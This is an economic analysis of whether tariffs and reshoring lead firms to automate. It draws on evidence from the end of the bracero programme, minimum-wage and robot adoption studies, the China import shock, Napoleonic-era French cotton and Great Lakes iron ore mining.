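The end of a farm-labour programme in 1964 provides some of the best evidence on both adoption and invention. From 1942, agreements between the United States and Mexico allowed Mexican labourers, known as braceros, to work on American farms for a season at a time. At its height the programme supplied almost half a million workers a year. In March 1962 the Kennedy administration sharply raised the wage that farmers had to offer braceros, and the Johnson administration ended the programme on 31 December 1964. Officials who supported ending it expected the pay and employment of American farm workers to rise.

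*Immigration Restrictions as Active Labor Market Policy* (Clemens, Lewis and Postel, 2017) used government archives to count the braceros who had worked in each state, then compared farm wages and employment before and after 1964 in states that had relied on them to different degrees. In a state where braceros made up 30% of seasonal farm labour, the paper's model predicted that wages would rise by about 12% if farmers didn't change how they worked, or by about 3% if they could change only how much of the old kind of equipment they used. The data ruled out both predictions. Wages rose no faster in states that had relied more on braceros than elsewhere, and farms there hired no more Americans.

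Farmers seem to have changed their methods instead. Machines that roughly doubled the tomatoes harvested per worker had been on sale since the late 1950s, but few growers had bought them. California's tomato growers, who had used more braceros than anyone, rapidly adopted the machines as soon as the braceros were gone. Growers in Ohio, which the change did not affect, made no such shift. Clemens and colleagues also found what they call suggestive evidence of similar changes in harvesting cotton and preparing sugar beet fields.

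No comparable machine was available for asparagus, strawberries, lettuce and several other crops. Clemens and colleagues tracked the output of six of these crops and found large, lasting falls for five of them in the exposed states relative to others. Working Immigrants' *Melons, pickles and post-Bracero employer response* (2017) summarises older studies of single crops that fit this pattern. One estimated that winter melon workers' wages rose by 67%, while melon acreage fell by 26% and production by 23%. In Michigan, pickling cucumber acreage fell in 1965 and 1966, then rose in 1967 as growers made more use of a mechanical harvester.

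The tomato growers responded by adopting, within a few years, a machine that already existed. In the model that Clemens and colleagues use, wages stay level because farmers switch to machines, so the pressure to automate never appears in the wage data. Likewise, if tariffs made factory workers scarce and firms responded quickly with robots, official wage figures might hardly move.

The other crops are at least as relevant to reshoring. When labour becomes expensive and no machine is ready, the producer may produce less, as the melon growers did. A firm that gives up a product rather than make it in Ohio at $30 an hour makes the same choice. But farmers can't move their fields abroad. The melon growers had to choose between paying local wages, using machines and growing less, whereas a kettle maker facing a tariff may be able to move production to another low-wage country.

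San used the same event to study invention. He searched American patents for harvesting and mowing machinery from 1948 to 1985 and assigned each one to the first crop mentioned in its text, which gave him 2,563 patents across 16 crops. Exposure varied widely by crop, with foreign workers making up 55% of seasonal labour in lettuce and 2% in tobacco. He compared patenting before and after the programme ended.

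Patents increased most for the crops that lost the most workers. Each additional percentage point in a crop's share of foreign labour in 1964 raised later patenting by about 3.3%. A typical difference between crops (one standard deviation, or 16.4 percentage points) raised it by 71%, adding nearly three patents a year to an earlier average of four. When San weighted patents by how often later ones cited them, a rough measure of quality, the effect of each percentage point fell to 2.3%.

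The kind of invention also matches the theory. Harvesting took about half of the labour these crops needed, and harvesting patents rose by 3.1% for each percentage point of exposure. Tending the growing plants took a quarter of the labour, and the estimate for those patents was 0.9%. The estimate for working the soil was slightly below zero. Neither of the two smaller estimates is statistically distinguishable from zero.

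San found that the effect peaked three to four years after the programme ended and lasted for at least fifteen. The speed of the response suggests that some of the machines were almost ready and that the shortage gave their inventors a reason to finish them. But patenting never dropped below its normal level afterwards, as it should have if the shortage had only brought forward patents that were coming anyway. This is better evidence for a lasting rise in invention than most studies of automation provide.

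Sixteen crops is a small sample, and sorting patents by the first crop they name is crude. But the result held when San tried four other ways of assigning patents, and when he used each crop's distance from Mexico to predict its reliance on Mexican workers. The larger doubt is whether factories would respond like farms. San says that progress in agriculture may be more labour-saving than progress elsewhere. Inventors also knew exactly which crops had lost their workers and that the programme was over for good, whereas a tariff that may change next year would give them much less information.

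Despite the inventions, farm values in the states that had used braceros fell more in the counties that had depended most on these workers, and the loss lasted until at least 1982.

### Ageing and wages across countries

Ageing makes labour scarce much more slowly than the end of the bracero programme did. In *Demographics and Automation* (2022), Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo compared countries from the early 1990s to the mid-2010s and found that those whose workforces aged faster adopted more industrial robots. Differences in ageing alone account for about 35% of the variation in robot adoption between countries. They suggest the cause is a shortage of middle-aged workers, who do most of the manual work in factories. Ageing countries also produced more automation patents.

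Germany, Japan and South Korea have aged quickly, but they also have large car or electronics industries that would use many robots anyway, which may explain some of the link between ageing and automation. Acemoglu and Restrepo address this partly by predicting ageing from birth rates decades earlier, which robots could not have affected. They also find that the response is stronger in industries that rely more on middle-aged workers. Even so, the evidence applies only loosely to tariffs, because no one can forecast them as far ahead as ageing. The people who will be fifty in 2046 are already thirty, so a robot maker can foresee a shortage of workers twenty years ahead.

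For invention outside farming, the most direct evidence comes from Antoine Dechezleprêtre, David Hémous, Morten Olsen and Carlo Zanella, who studied machinery patents from the late 1990s to 2011. They used keywords to identify automation patents. Because a machine maker cares more about its customers' wages than its own, they estimated the wages each firm's customers paid, based on the countries where the firm had previously patented. A 1% rise in low-skilled wages raised automation patents by 2–5%, while a rise in high-skilled wages tended to reduce them. The second result makes sense if machines need skilled technicians, whose higher wages make automation more expensive.

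On those estimates, a lasting 10% rise in low-skill wages would increase automation patents by roughly 20% to 60%. This large effect assumes that wages rise across a machine maker's whole market. If wages rose only in the United States, a Japanese robot company that makes a fifth of its sales there would see only about a fifth of the effect. Reshoring could also reduce demand for labour in Vietnam or Mexico and hold down wages, which would weaken the incentive to invent machines for factories there.

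A second patent study, the Cato Institute's *Minimum Wage Increases Hurt Lower Skilled Workers*, reports that US companies applied for more automation patents after their headquarters state raised its minimum wage, and that larger increases led to more applications. Cato is a libertarian think tank that argues against minimum wages. The measure is also less suitable than the one based on customers' wages, because a company based in California may sell most of its machines elsewhere. Cato suggests that software companies may invent for employers such as restaurants, and that manufacturers may invent for themselves. Of the two, only manufacturers would need to be near the wage rise to have a reason to invent.

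### Minimum wages and factory robots

The closest evidence on premise 2 for American factories comes from *Minimum Wages and Rise of the Robots* (Brynjolfsson, Li and colleagues, 2026), which combined confidential census records with customs data from 1992 to 2021. The sample contained about 240,000 single-plant manufacturing firms, according to *Top AI economist who found ‘significant and disproportionate impact’ on entry-level jobs* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The study counted a firm as an adopter once it began importing robots from Japan, Germany or Switzerland. A 10% increase in the minimum wage raised robot adoption by roughly 8% of its mean.

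States that raise their minimum wages differ in other ways from those that don't, so the researchers also compared firms in neighbouring counties on opposite sides of a state border, which share much the same local economy but have different wage laws. This comparison gave an estimate of 8.4%, close to the national result.

An 8% increase in the adoption rate is modest. In the first section's imagined industry, it would raise the yearly rate from 4% to 4.32%, which over ten years has roughly the same effect as making every purchase a year earlier. According to econlife (2026), the researchers suspect that the effect is larger for today's firms than their average, because adoption accelerated in the later years of the data.

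The response looks stronger given how few factory workers earn the minimum wage. If workers at or near the minimum receive a fifth of a firm's wage bill, a 10% increase in the minimum adds only about 2% to the firm's labour cost. An 8% rise in adoption would then be four times the rise in cost. Many firms may have been close to their break-even wage, or robots may mostly do the low-paid jobs. Something other than wages may also have contributed to the rise in adoption.

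*What's Across the Border?* (Jha, Neumark and Rodriguez-Lopez, 2026) challenges the border method itself, which is a reason for caution. It re-examines a well-known study of American restaurants that compared neighbouring counties and found that minimum wages did not reduce employment. Jha and his co-authors overturned that result by comparing places within commuting zones that cross state borders, which they consider better approximations of a local economy. They argue that the county comparison biases the estimated effect on employment upwards. They did not study robots, but if employment was already growing faster on the side of the border with the higher minimum wage, firms there might have bought more robots for that reason too, in which case the 8% would be too high.

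The customs records also miss some buyers. A small manufacturer that orders a robot cell from an integrator in Michigan may never import anything itself, even if the robot arm comes from Japan. Because the sample covers only firms with one plant, it leaves out the large carmakers. Lichtenberg adds that the researchers did not measure what happened to the workers. Robert Seamans, one of the researchers, says in NYU Stern's *Minimum Wage Hikes Accelerate the Robot Revolution* that the findings do not imply that minimum wages are inherently harmful.

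Studies of other countries also link higher labour costs to more automation, though the results vary. Fan, Hu and Tang (2021) compared neighbouring Chinese cities on opposite sides of provincial borders. They found that minimum wages had almost no effect on robot imports from 2004 to 2007. From 2008 to 2012, a 10% increase in the minimum wage raised a firm's probability of adopting robots by 0.11 percentage points, or about one additional firm in 900. That was more than half the usual rate, since only 0.19% of firms adopted robots in an average year.

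The break-even rule predicts this change between the two periods. A 10% rise in wages won't lead a firm to automate if its break-even wage is three times what it pays. After pay has risen for several years, or robots have become cheaper and better, the same 10% rise can. This is probably also why no single estimate of how firms respond to wages will hold for every industry or decade.

Larger firms seem to automate more when wages rise. After Turkey raised its minimum wage by 33.5% in 2016, medium-sized and large firms imported more robots, but the average effect across firms of all sizes was not statistically significant. Freeman, Liu and colleagues, in *Minimum Wages and the Rise of Firms' Robot Adoption in China*, also found larger effects among large firms and in industries with a lot of routine work. Larger production volumes lower the wage at which a robot pays for itself, so a policy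 that brought work home to many small suppliers would probably lead to fewer robots than one that brought the same work to a few large plants.

Employers outside manufacturing respond to wages too. *Minimum Wage Hikes and Technology Adoption* gives the example of the restaurant chain Wendy's, which began installing ordering kiosks in 2017 after its labour costs rose in 2016.

### From a wage floor to a tariff

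A minimum wage changes one number in the break-even rule, the wage. It does not raise the price of a robot, and it affects a manufacturer's sales only slightly, through any cost increase the firm passes on to customers. A tariff can change the wage, the price of the machine and the firm's sales at once.

The machine from the worked example costs $150,000 a year and saves 0.8 hours of labour per unit. For a domestic firm that makes 4,500 units a year and pays workers $40 an hour, it would save $144,000 in labour a year, slightly less than it costs.

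| What changes | Wages saved in a year | Machine cost in a year | Does the firm buy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $144,000 | $150,000 | No |
| Wage rises 10% | $158,400 | $150,000 | Yes |
| Wage and machine cost both rise 10% | $158,400 | $165,000 | No |
| Wage rises 10%, sales fall 10% | $142,560 | $150,000 | No |
| Sales rise 10%, wage unchanged | $158,400 | $150,000 | Yes |

The minimum-wage studies estimate the effect in the second row. A duty on robots can cancel that effect, and so can a duty on steel that makes the firm's product too expensive for some of its customers. A tariff that keeps out a foreign rival could lead the firm to buy the machine even if wages don't change. Multiplying the 8% from Brynjolfsson and colleagues by a forecast of how much tariffs will raise wages would therefore estimate only the part of tariffs' effect on robots that comes through wages.

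When work relocates from a factory paying $8 to one paying $40, the wage becomes five times as high, and none of these studies covers a change that large. Scaling up an estimate for a 10% rise would be meaningless. The break-even rule and the experience of the tomato and melon growers are better guides here.

The effect of dearer labour on automation may also fade over time. San points out that if plentiful labour discourages labour-saving inventions, then a wave of AI that frees workers or lowers their wages will discourage further automation. The same would apply to robots that firms buy because of a tariff. Once the robots have replaced some of the scarce workers, other firms can hire more easily and the pressure on wages eases. A tariff is therefore more likely to bring adoption forward than to raise its rate permanently. The main evidence against applying this reasoning to invention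 is that patenting in San's study stayed high for fifteen years or more.

Invention also takes longer than most recent tariffs have lasted. Patents for the bracero crops took three to four years to peak, and turning a patent into a machine that a factory can order takes longer still. Neither the emergency tariffs of 2025 nor the Section 122 tariff that replaced them lasted much more than a year. But the 2018 duties on Chinese goods have been in place for eight years, so if American tariffs have led anyone to invent a labour-saving machine, it most likely makes something that used to come from China.

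## Whether shelter from imports weakens the motive to automate

Unlike a minimum wage, a tariff shelters a firm from foreign rivals by making their goods more expensive. Premise 3 is that this shelter does not remove the firm's motive to improve. Most of the evidence comes from the China shock, when import competition increased, but two older cases, French cotton and North American iron ore, are closer to a direct test.

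### How a rival changes the value of a machine

The price of the product cancels out of the break-even rule only if the firm sells the same number of units with or without the machine. If customers buy from whoever is cheapest, the machine also affects how much the firm sells.

The home producer in the worked example can make its product by hand for $60 a unit, or by machine for $28 a unit plus $150,000 a year for the machine. Suppose home customers buy 9,000 units a year, and a high tariff leaves the market to this firm and one domestic rival. Both charge $70 and neither tries to win the other's customers, so the firm sells 4,500 units. Without the tariff, customers would buy from the cheapest seller, and the firm could supply all 9,000 units if it bought the machine before its rival did.

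| Price of imports, with duty | Units sold with the machine | Yearly gain before the machine's cost | What the firm does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above $70 | 4,500 | $144,000 | Keeps working by hand |
| $60 | 9,000 | $288,000 | Buys the machine |
| $50 | 9,000 | $198,000 | Buys the machine |
| $40 | 9,000 | $108,000 | Closes |

Economists call the motive in the second and third rows "escape from competition". Once imports cost $60 or less, the firm makes no profit producing by hand, so it gains much more from the machine than it did with the tariff in place. In the last row, competition has removed the profits that would have paid for the machine, an effect economists associate with Joseph Schumpeter. Together, the two effects make investment follow an inverted U, with the most investment at a moderate level of competition.

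A tariff can therefore lead the same firm to automate or to keep working by hand, depending on the rate. If imports cost $40 before duty, the firm automates under a 25% tariff, which raises their price to $50, but continues by hand under an 80% tariff, which raises it to $72.

Philippe Aghion and four co-authors gave the inverted-U hypothesis its best-known form in 2005. In their model, the effect of competition on innovation depends on how far apart the firms in an industry are. A firm level with its rivals can escape competition by getting one step ahead, but a firm far behind gains little by catching up if competition is strong, because the firms it would join already earn low profits. When competition is weak, level firms have little reason to pull ahead, so most industries stay level and a little more competition leads them to innovate faster. When competition is already strong, more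 industries have a leader and some laggards, and further competition discourages the laggards from innovating.

A firm also needs cash to automate. If it can't borrow the $600,000 for the machine, it has to save the money out of profits, and when imports cost $60 it makes no profit until it owns the machine.

### Jobs in the regions that competed with China

American imports from China grew from $26 billion in 1991 to $330 billion in 2007, in 2007 dollars. Autor, Dorn and Hanson (2013), in *The China Syndrome*, estimated what this did to local employment. They divided the mainland United States into 722 commuting zones, which are clusters of counties that share a labour market, and calculated each zone's exposure from the industries it had at the start:

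exposure = sum over industries of (zone's share of the industry's US jobs × growth in Chinese imports) ÷ workers in the zone.

Suppose a zone has 10,000 workers, including 1,000 of the country's 50,000 furniture workers. If furniture imports from China grow by $1 billion, the formula assigns the zone 2% of that growth, or $20 million. Its exposure is $2,000 per worker.

Imports can also grow because Americans want more furniture, which would help American furniture makers too and hide some of the damage. Autor, Dorn and Hanson therefore predicted each zone's exposure from China's exports to eight other rich countries, including Germany and Japan. They found that each additional $1,000 of imports per worker over a decade lowered manufacturing employment by about 0.6 percentage points of the working-age population. The furniture zone would lose about 1.2 points. They estimated that the whole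 country lost about 1.53 million manufacturing jobs this way between 1990 and 2007, or 21% of the decline in manufacturing's share of the working-age population. This estimate includes only the import growth they traced to China's own rise, and including all of the growth would raise the share to 44%.

These estimates measure jobs, and a factory that closes loses jobs without automating anything. Import growth may also have been a result of industrial decline rather than its cause. If new technology had weakened labour-intensive industries in every rich country at once, Chinese imports would have grown in all of them, and predicting import growth from eight other countries' imports would not remove the problem. Autor and colleagues say they can't categorically rule this out. But they find that the zones which later faced the most Chinese competition were not already losing factory jobs unusually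 fast in the 1970s and 1980s. They also control for each zone's share of routine jobs, the kind most open to automation. Zones with a larger share of these jobs lost more manufacturing employment, whatever their exposure to China.

### Patents, computers and capital

Economists have also asked what the surviving firms did, and at first sight their answers conflict.

*Trade Induced Technical Change?* (Bloom, Draca and Van Reenen, 2016) covers firms in twelve European countries between 1996 and 2007. Where China's share of an industry's imports rose by ten percentage points, firms filed 3.2% more patents, had 3.6% more computers per worker, and had 2.6% higher total factor productivity (output per unit of all inputs combined). Allowing each industry its own trend roughly halved all three figures. Firms with few patents or low productivity also shrank and closed faster than others. Upgrading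 within firms and this shift towards better firms together accounted for 14% of Europe's technological upgrading from 2000 to 2007, with each contributing about half of that.

American companies, by contrast, seem to have innovated less as competition from Chinese imports grew. Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2020), in *Foreign Competition and Domestic Innovation*, matched more than 170,000 patents to about 6,000 publicly listed companies. For each percentage point of the home market that Chinese imports gained, a company's research spending fell by 0.95%, and its patents fell too.

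*Opposing Firm-Level Responses to the China Shock* (Aghion, Bergeaud and colleagues, 2024), the third study, separates Chinese competition with a firm's products from Chinese supply of its inputs, which the other studies combine. A French firm that makes women's jackets from polyester cloth loses customers when Chinese jackets arrive, while one that buys trousers to embroider gains when Chinese trousers arrive. Industry statistics put both firms in "apparel" and treat them as equally exposed. The study used French customs records to distinguish them, measuring how far China had entered the markets for the goods each firm exported in 1999 and, separately, for the goods it imported. Competition with a firm's output reduced its sales, employment and patents, mainly among firms with low productivity. Chinese inputs had the opposite effect, though it was often too small to be statistically significant.

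| Study | Firms and years | More Chinese imports | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bloom and colleagues | 12 European countries, 1996–2007 | 10 points more of an industry's imports | Patents +3.2%, computers per worker +3.6%, productivity +2.6% |
| Autor and colleagues | Listed US companies, 1991–2007 | 1 point more of the home market | Research spending −0.95%, capital −1.28%, workers −0.75%, fewer patents |
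| Aghion and colleagues | French manufacturers that trade, 2000–2007 | Goods that compete with the firm's output | Fewer patents, lower sales, fewer jobs |
| Aghion and colleagues | The same firms | Goods that the firm uses as inputs | Small gains, often not significant |

The two larger studies measure competition differently, so the sizes of their effects aren't directly comparable. But the difference in measures doesn't explain why the effects differ in sign. When Bloom and his co-authors divided Chinese imports by domestic production instead of total imports, their estimates remained positive.

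### Why Europe and America might differ

Much of the conflict over patents comes from a problem in the European data. Bloom and his co-authors added one to every firm's patent count before taking logarithms, because zero has no logarithm. Campbell and Mau (2020), in *On “Trade Induced Technical Change”*, examined how this affected the results for textile firms when Europe removed its quotas on Chinese goods. In industries where the quotas had been binding, the average firm had 0.72 patents in 2000, compared with 1.97 in the others. By 2005 both averages had fallen by 94%, largely because recent applications were still pending when the data were collected. Adding one makes the fall 39% in the first group and 63% in the second, so the firms that faced Chinese competition appear to have done much better, even though patents fell by the same percentage in both groups.

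Bloom and his co-authors had also run a check with a statistical model that can handle zeros, but the code contained errors, one of which was adding one again. As Campbell and Mau corrected the errors one by one, the estimated effect of Chinese imports went from 0.40 to −0.15, then to 0.12 and finally to −0.73. Only the last of these corrected estimates is statistically significant.

In *A reply to Campbell and Mau*, Bloom, Draca and Van Reenen (2021) rightly point out that patents are one of nine results. The other results matter more for automation, but not all of them are secure either. FREE Policy Briefs' *Trade Induced Technological Change* (2019), which presents earlier work by Campbell and Mau, reports that the link with computers per worker is no longer statistically significant once trends are included. The productivity result still holds, though a simpler measure, value added per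 worker, shows no effect.

American patenting boomed in computers and stagnated in chemicals well before 1991. Computers later faced far more Chinese competition, so a raw comparison of sectors makes imports appear to encourage invention. Autor and colleagues found the decline in patenting after allowing for these earlier trends, and again when they sorted patents by technology instead of by company. They found no similar decline at universities and government bodies, which don't compete with imports. The American and French evidence on patents, which is considerably better than the European evidence, points to less invention in firms whose products compete with imports.

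Cheaper inputs may explain part of the remaining difference between the European and American results. In the European study, firms whose suppliers' industries faced more Chinese imports had markedly more computers per worker and higher productivity, but not detectably more patents. Aghion and colleagues suggest that the results could differ because European and American firms use Chinese goods as inputs to different degrees, and that the American results mainly reflect imports competing with the products firms sell.

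Autor and his co-authors favor the inverted-U explanation. Other researchers have found wider gaps between leading and lagging firms in American industries than in European ones, so the United States should have more laggards for competition to discourage. Within the United States, the damage was concentrated among companies that were already less profitable and used less capital. Laggards also suffered most in France. But a simpler explanation that fits the same facts is that the least profitable firms have the least cash, so they would cut research first even if they had as much to gain from it as other firms. The studies don't show whether these firms lacked the motive to do research or the money. The difference matters for policy because a loan would fix only a lack of money.

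These results measure automation only indirectly. A patent can cover either a new kettle or a machine that makes kettles. The number of computers per worker is a closer measure, but it can rise without anyone buying a computer. If a plant with 58 computers and 100 workers dismisses ten people who never used one, its ratio rises by 11%. Bloom and his co-authors say their results hold when they control for changes in employment, so this is unlikely to explain the whole effect.

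Each point of Chinese competition cut an American company's capital by 1.28% and its workforce by 0.75%, which suggests slightly less equipment per worker, although the margins of error are wide enough that the true difference could be zero. Research spending fell at about the same rate as sales. American companies under pressure from China seem to have shrunk without automating enough to show in these figures, contrary to what the escape mechanism would predict.

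### Why a tariff does not run the shock backwards

The China studies compare firms and regions while imports were rising, and several of the changes they record don't reverse when imports fall. Even if imports made American companies invest less, a tariff wouldn't necessarily make them invest more, so premise 3 can't be supported by simply reversing the studies' findings.

Plants that have closed are the clearest example. Suppose the home producer in the example faced imports at $40. A 12% tariff would have been enough to keep it open with the machine, since at about $45 a unit, sales to the whole market would just cover the machine's yearly cost. If it had already closed, reopening would mean paying for a building, recruitment and new suppliers, which might add $1 million to the investment, or $200,000 a year at the same 20% charge. Rebuilding would then require a tariff of about 67%, which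 would raise the import price to about $67.

The value of skills is harder to estimate. *Technology Adoption and Productivity Growth* (Juhász, Squicciarini and Voigtländer, 2024) found that French cotton mill owners during the first Industrial Revolution learned to organise mechanised spinning by trial and error, so productivity rose well after the machines arrived. An industry that has lost the people who learned this way may have to repeat the process. A new plant still has one advantage over an old one, because its owner can design it around current machines from the start.

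*On the Persistence of the China Shock* (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2021) finds that Chinese import competition levelled off in 2010, but that the local economies more exposed to it still had lower manufacturing employment and lower incomes in 2019. Because imports stayed at the higher level throughout, this shows that regions did not adapt to the competition, but it does not settle whether removing it would reverse the damage.

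The mix of firms has also changed, because competition did the most harm to weak companies, many of which have since shrunk or closed. The survivors are more likely to be firms that gain from staying ahead, and a tariff eases the pressure on them. A tariff also stops the shift from less to more advanced firms, which accounted for half of the European upgrading, because it can keep today's least advanced firms in business. Firms that closed in 2005 might have used the protection to catch up, but a tariff now can't bring them back.

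A tariff on everything from China protects a French jacket maker from Chinese rivals but raises costs for an embroiderer that uses Chinese inputs. Aghion and colleagues cite a study by Amiti and Konings in which a fall of ten percentage points in input tariffs raised productivity by 12% at firms that imported those inputs. If raising input tariffs has the opposite effect, a broad tariff could hurt these firms more than having fewer rivals helps them.

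The origin of the imports also matters. Bloom and his co-authors found that imports from rich countries, unlike those from China and other developing countries, had no significant effect on innovation. A tariff on German or Japanese goods might therefore have little effect on a firm's motive to improve, even if it affects prices a good deal.

### French cotton behind the blockade

The best example of protection helping mechanisation dates from the Napoleonic Wars. Britain led the world in mechanised cotton spinning, and France was well behind. The war and Napoleon's blockade of British trade kept out much of the British competition. Smugglers still brought British goods to the continent, often through southern Europe, so some parts of the French Empire had much more protection than others.

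In *Temporary Protection and Technology Adoption*, Juhász (2018) compared these regions. Between 1803 and 1815, those that became better protected from British trade expanded their mechanised spinning capacity more than those that remained exposed to it. After the war, regions that had gained capacity because of this protection continued to have more mechanised spinning. Their industry also produced more value per inhabitant up to the second half of the nineteenth century, but not later.

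This is unusually good evidence because the degree of protection depended on the course of a war and the routes of smugglers. Governments tend to protect industries that are promising or politically powerful, and either trait could explain what happens to an industry afterwards. The evidence also bears directly on premise 3, since a spinning machine does work that people used to do by hand. However, if some spinners moved from exposed regions to sheltered ones, part of the difference between regions would be relocation, and France as a whole would have mechanised less than the comparison suggests.

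### Iron ore before the Brazilians came

For nearly a century, steelmakers around the Great Lakes bought their iron ore from mines in Minnesota and nearby. The extra cost of shipping Brazilian ore to Chicago instead of Europe was a third to a half of the ore's European price, which protected the local mines about as well as a tariff of that size would have. In the early 1980s, steel production collapsed on both sides of the Atlantic, the price of Brazilian ore fell, and importers began to offer it in Chicago and Cleveland for $12 to $15 a ton less than Minnesota ore.

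Schmitz (2005), in *What Determines Productivity?*, studied what the mines did next. Output per hour of work had barely changed in a decade, then doubled within a few years. Most of the gain came from changes to work rules; in Minnesota, closing the worst mines contributed at most 7% of it. Before the crisis, machine operators were not allowed to make simple repairs, and repair staff were divided into almost thirty job categories, so a machine might stand idle while a welder waited for a pipefitter. At Minntac, the largest Minnesota mine, repair work fell from more than half of all hours to about 28%.

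Shelter from imports had allowed this waste to persist because the industry had the money to pay for it. In *Mining Surplus*, Greenwood and Weiss (2013) model the industry as one in which companies and unions split the surplus profit. Towns took a share through a tax on each ton. Domestic competition did not help, because anyone who opened a new mine had to put it where the ore was and deal with the same towns and union. One steel company opened a mine in the late 1970s and signed essentially the same labour contract.

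The mines are a good example of sheltered producers falling behind their own potential, but not of competition causing automation. Technology changed little in the 1980s, and investment relative to output fell to record lows. The manager of one Minnesota mine told the *Wall Street Journal* that "we're hesitant to buy new equipment because of uncertainty about ore demand." Capital per worker still soared at the Canadian mines because so many workers had left, so using that ratio to measure automation would wrongly suggest that automation had surged.

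Slack of this kind can still hold automation back, because a machine that stands idle saves less labour. If work rules kept the machine in the worked example to 7,500 units a year instead of 10,000, its break-even wage would rise from $18.75 to $25. Rules can also cancel the saving. Diesel locomotives needed nobody to shovel coal, but Schmitz notes that American railways kept firemen on board for decades.

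Something other than foreign competition could also have removed the slack. The Robe River mine in Australia faced no crisis in 1986, when new owners abruptly scrapped its restrictive work rules. They met resistance, and the mine shut for a time, but its output per hour tripled over roughly the next five years.

### What separates the two cases

The French spinners could copy a better technology that British mills had already proven, but they lacked the experience to run it at a competitive cost. Protection gave them customers while they learned. The Great Lakes mines already had adequate equipment but used it badly, and more years of protection would have let them continue to do so.

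Competition inside the protected market also differed. A French spinner who mechanised could still take business from other French spinners, whereas every Minnesota mine worked under much the same contracts and taxes. The expected length of the shelter probably mattered too. The war could end in any year, and a French mill owner who had not caught up by then would face competition from Lancashire again. Minnesota's mines were sheltered by their distance from Brazil, which would not change.

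Protection is therefore most likely to speed up automation where domestic firms are behind, the machines they need already exist, they compete with one another, and they expect protection to last long enough for them to learn but not forever. It also has to leave machines and materials affordable. Only part of American manufacturing meets these conditions. In an interview with the American Economic Association (2017), Juhász warned against using her findings to defend American tariffs. She said that infant-industry arguments "really only work for countries not at the technology frontier", and that American steelmakers have had every chance to acquire know-how.

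An American maker of lithium batteries, unlike a steelmaker, has something to learn from the leading producers, which are Chinese. But Juhász also pointed out that multinational companies now move technology and people around the world far more easily than anyone could in 1806. The battery maker might learn faster in a joint venture with a Chinese rival than behind a tariff that keeps the rival out.

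## Whether production comes home, and whether it comes home automated

The French spinners and the Great Lakes miners already worked inside the protected market, but the popular argument about tariffs and robots is mostly about work that is still abroad. Premise 4 is that protection brings this work home. Economists disagree about how much has come back, partly because they count it in different ways.

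### Counting what comes back

One way is to measure how much of an industry's production is domestic. Dijkstra and Wacker (2025), in *Robots, shoring patterns, and employment*, use this ratio:

domestic input ratio = (value added + domestic inputs) ÷ gross output.

Value added is what the industry's own workers and machines contribute. Gross output is value added plus all the inputs the industry buys, at home or abroad. Suppose a carmaker's $100 million of output includes $40 million of value added, $35 million of American parts and $25 million of foreign parts. Its ratio is 75%, because value added and American parts total $75 million. If it replaces $5 million of Mexican wiring with wiring from Texas, the ratio rises to 80%.

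The ratio can also change when no production has moved. If foreign parts become a fifth cheaper, it rises from 75% to 79%. A switch from Chinese to Vietnamese parts leaves it at 75%, even though production has moved. The Texan wiring counts as fully domestic even if its copper came from Mexico. Finished goods are a bigger gap, because the ratio covers only factory inputs and so excludes kettles that the maker in Vietnam ships ready for sale.

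Surveying managers about whether they have moved production back avoids these problems. But the answers don't distinguish a firm that brought back one component from one that brought back a factory, and they miss firms that were about to move production abroad but stayed.

Company announcements are the easiest evidence of reshoring to collect and the least reliable. The most common example in this literature is the two "Speedfactories" that Adidas opened in Ansbach, Germany, and in Atlanta. According to *Robots and Reshoring* (Faber, 2020), they made 500,000 pairs of shoes a year, mainly with robots, and employed about 160 people, compared with more than 1,000 in a typical factory in Asia. In November 2019 Adidas announced that it would close both and use the technology at suppliers in Asia, but a tally of reshoring announcements would still include them.

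### Two claims that sound alike

People often merge two claims about robots and reshoring. The first is that automation makes reshoring possible, so cheaper robots bring work home even without a tariff. The second is that reshoring makes firms automate, so a tariff that brings work home also increases robot purchases. Both held in the worked example at tariffs between 54% and 114%, where the work would not have returned without the machine, and the firm would not have bought the machine if the work had stayed abroad. The argument that protection speeds automation depends on the second claim, but nearly all the research is about the first.

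That research is still relevant to premise 4, because a better robot narrows the gap between home and foreign costs, much as a tariff does. If firms bring back little production when robots improve, they may also bring back little under a moderate tariff.

The evidence for the second claim is mostly anecdotal. Dijkstra and Wacker describe Woom, a maker of children's bicycles that planned to move production from Bangladesh to an almost fully automated factory in Poland. Full automation proved infeasible, and the plant still employs manual workers. The Speedfactories also needed people to lace the shoes.

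### American robots and Mexican jobs

Faber's study is the most careful test of whether robots in a rich country take work from a poorer one. He divided Mexico into local labour markets and assigned American robots to each, much as Autor, Dorn and Hanson assigned Chinese imports to American regions. If a place had 2% of Mexico's electronics export workers in 1990, he assigned it 2% of the robots that the American electronics industry later added, adjusted for how far that industry relied on Mexican imports.

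American firms might buy robots because of changes in Mexico, such as rising wages. Faber therefore predicted American robot use from robot use in other countries, and reliance on Mexico from a general index of how much each industry offshored.

Between 1990 and 2015, the share of working-age people with jobs grew by 0.43 percentage points less in a Mexican area with average exposure to American robots than it would have without them. Across Mexico, that is about 270,000 jobs, or slightly more than one for every robot installed in the United States. Low-educated machine operators lost the most. Mexican exports and the number of export plants fell by similar proportions, and Faber found no significant effect on exports to countries other than the United States.

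The result holds up under most of the obvious checks. Places that later faced many American robots were not already on a different path between 1970 and 1990, and the effect remains after leaving out any one industry, including cars. But it appears only after 2000, and it becomes statistically insignificant in an analysis that uses the number of jobs instead of the employment rate and weights small and large places equally.

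*Does Automation in Rich Countries Hurt Developing Ones?* (Artuc, Christiaensen and Winkler, 2019) used Mexican export records from 2004 to 2014 and found that one more American robot per thousand workers lowered the growth of exports per worker to the United States by 6.7%. Robot use rose by only about half a robot per thousand workers, so the loss was closer to 3.4%. The paper found no effect on overall wage employment, so its results match the other study's on trade but not on jobs.

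Neither result shows that factories returned to the United States. Faber notes that the missing jobs could equally reflect production that never moved to Mexico. Dijkstra and Wacker cite work by De Backer and co-authors in which robots slowed offshoring in rich countries but did not lead firms to bring jobs back. The scale is also modest, since Faber estimates that only about 5% of American robots compete with workers in Mexico.

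### Do industries with more robots bring work back?

Astrid Krenz, Klaus Prettner and Holger Strulik measured reshoring using international input-output tables. They reported in a post for the LSE Business Review that one more robot per thousand workers is associated with about 3.5% more reshoring. The estimate fell to 2.5% when they predicted each country's robot use from that of countries with a similar mix of industries to isolate the causal effect.

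These percentages apply to the amount of reshoring, which is already small. American robot density rose by 1.6 robots per thousand workers between 2024 and 2025. If an industry would have reshored 1% of its inputs in a normal year, a rise of that size would increase the share to between 1.04% and 1.06%.

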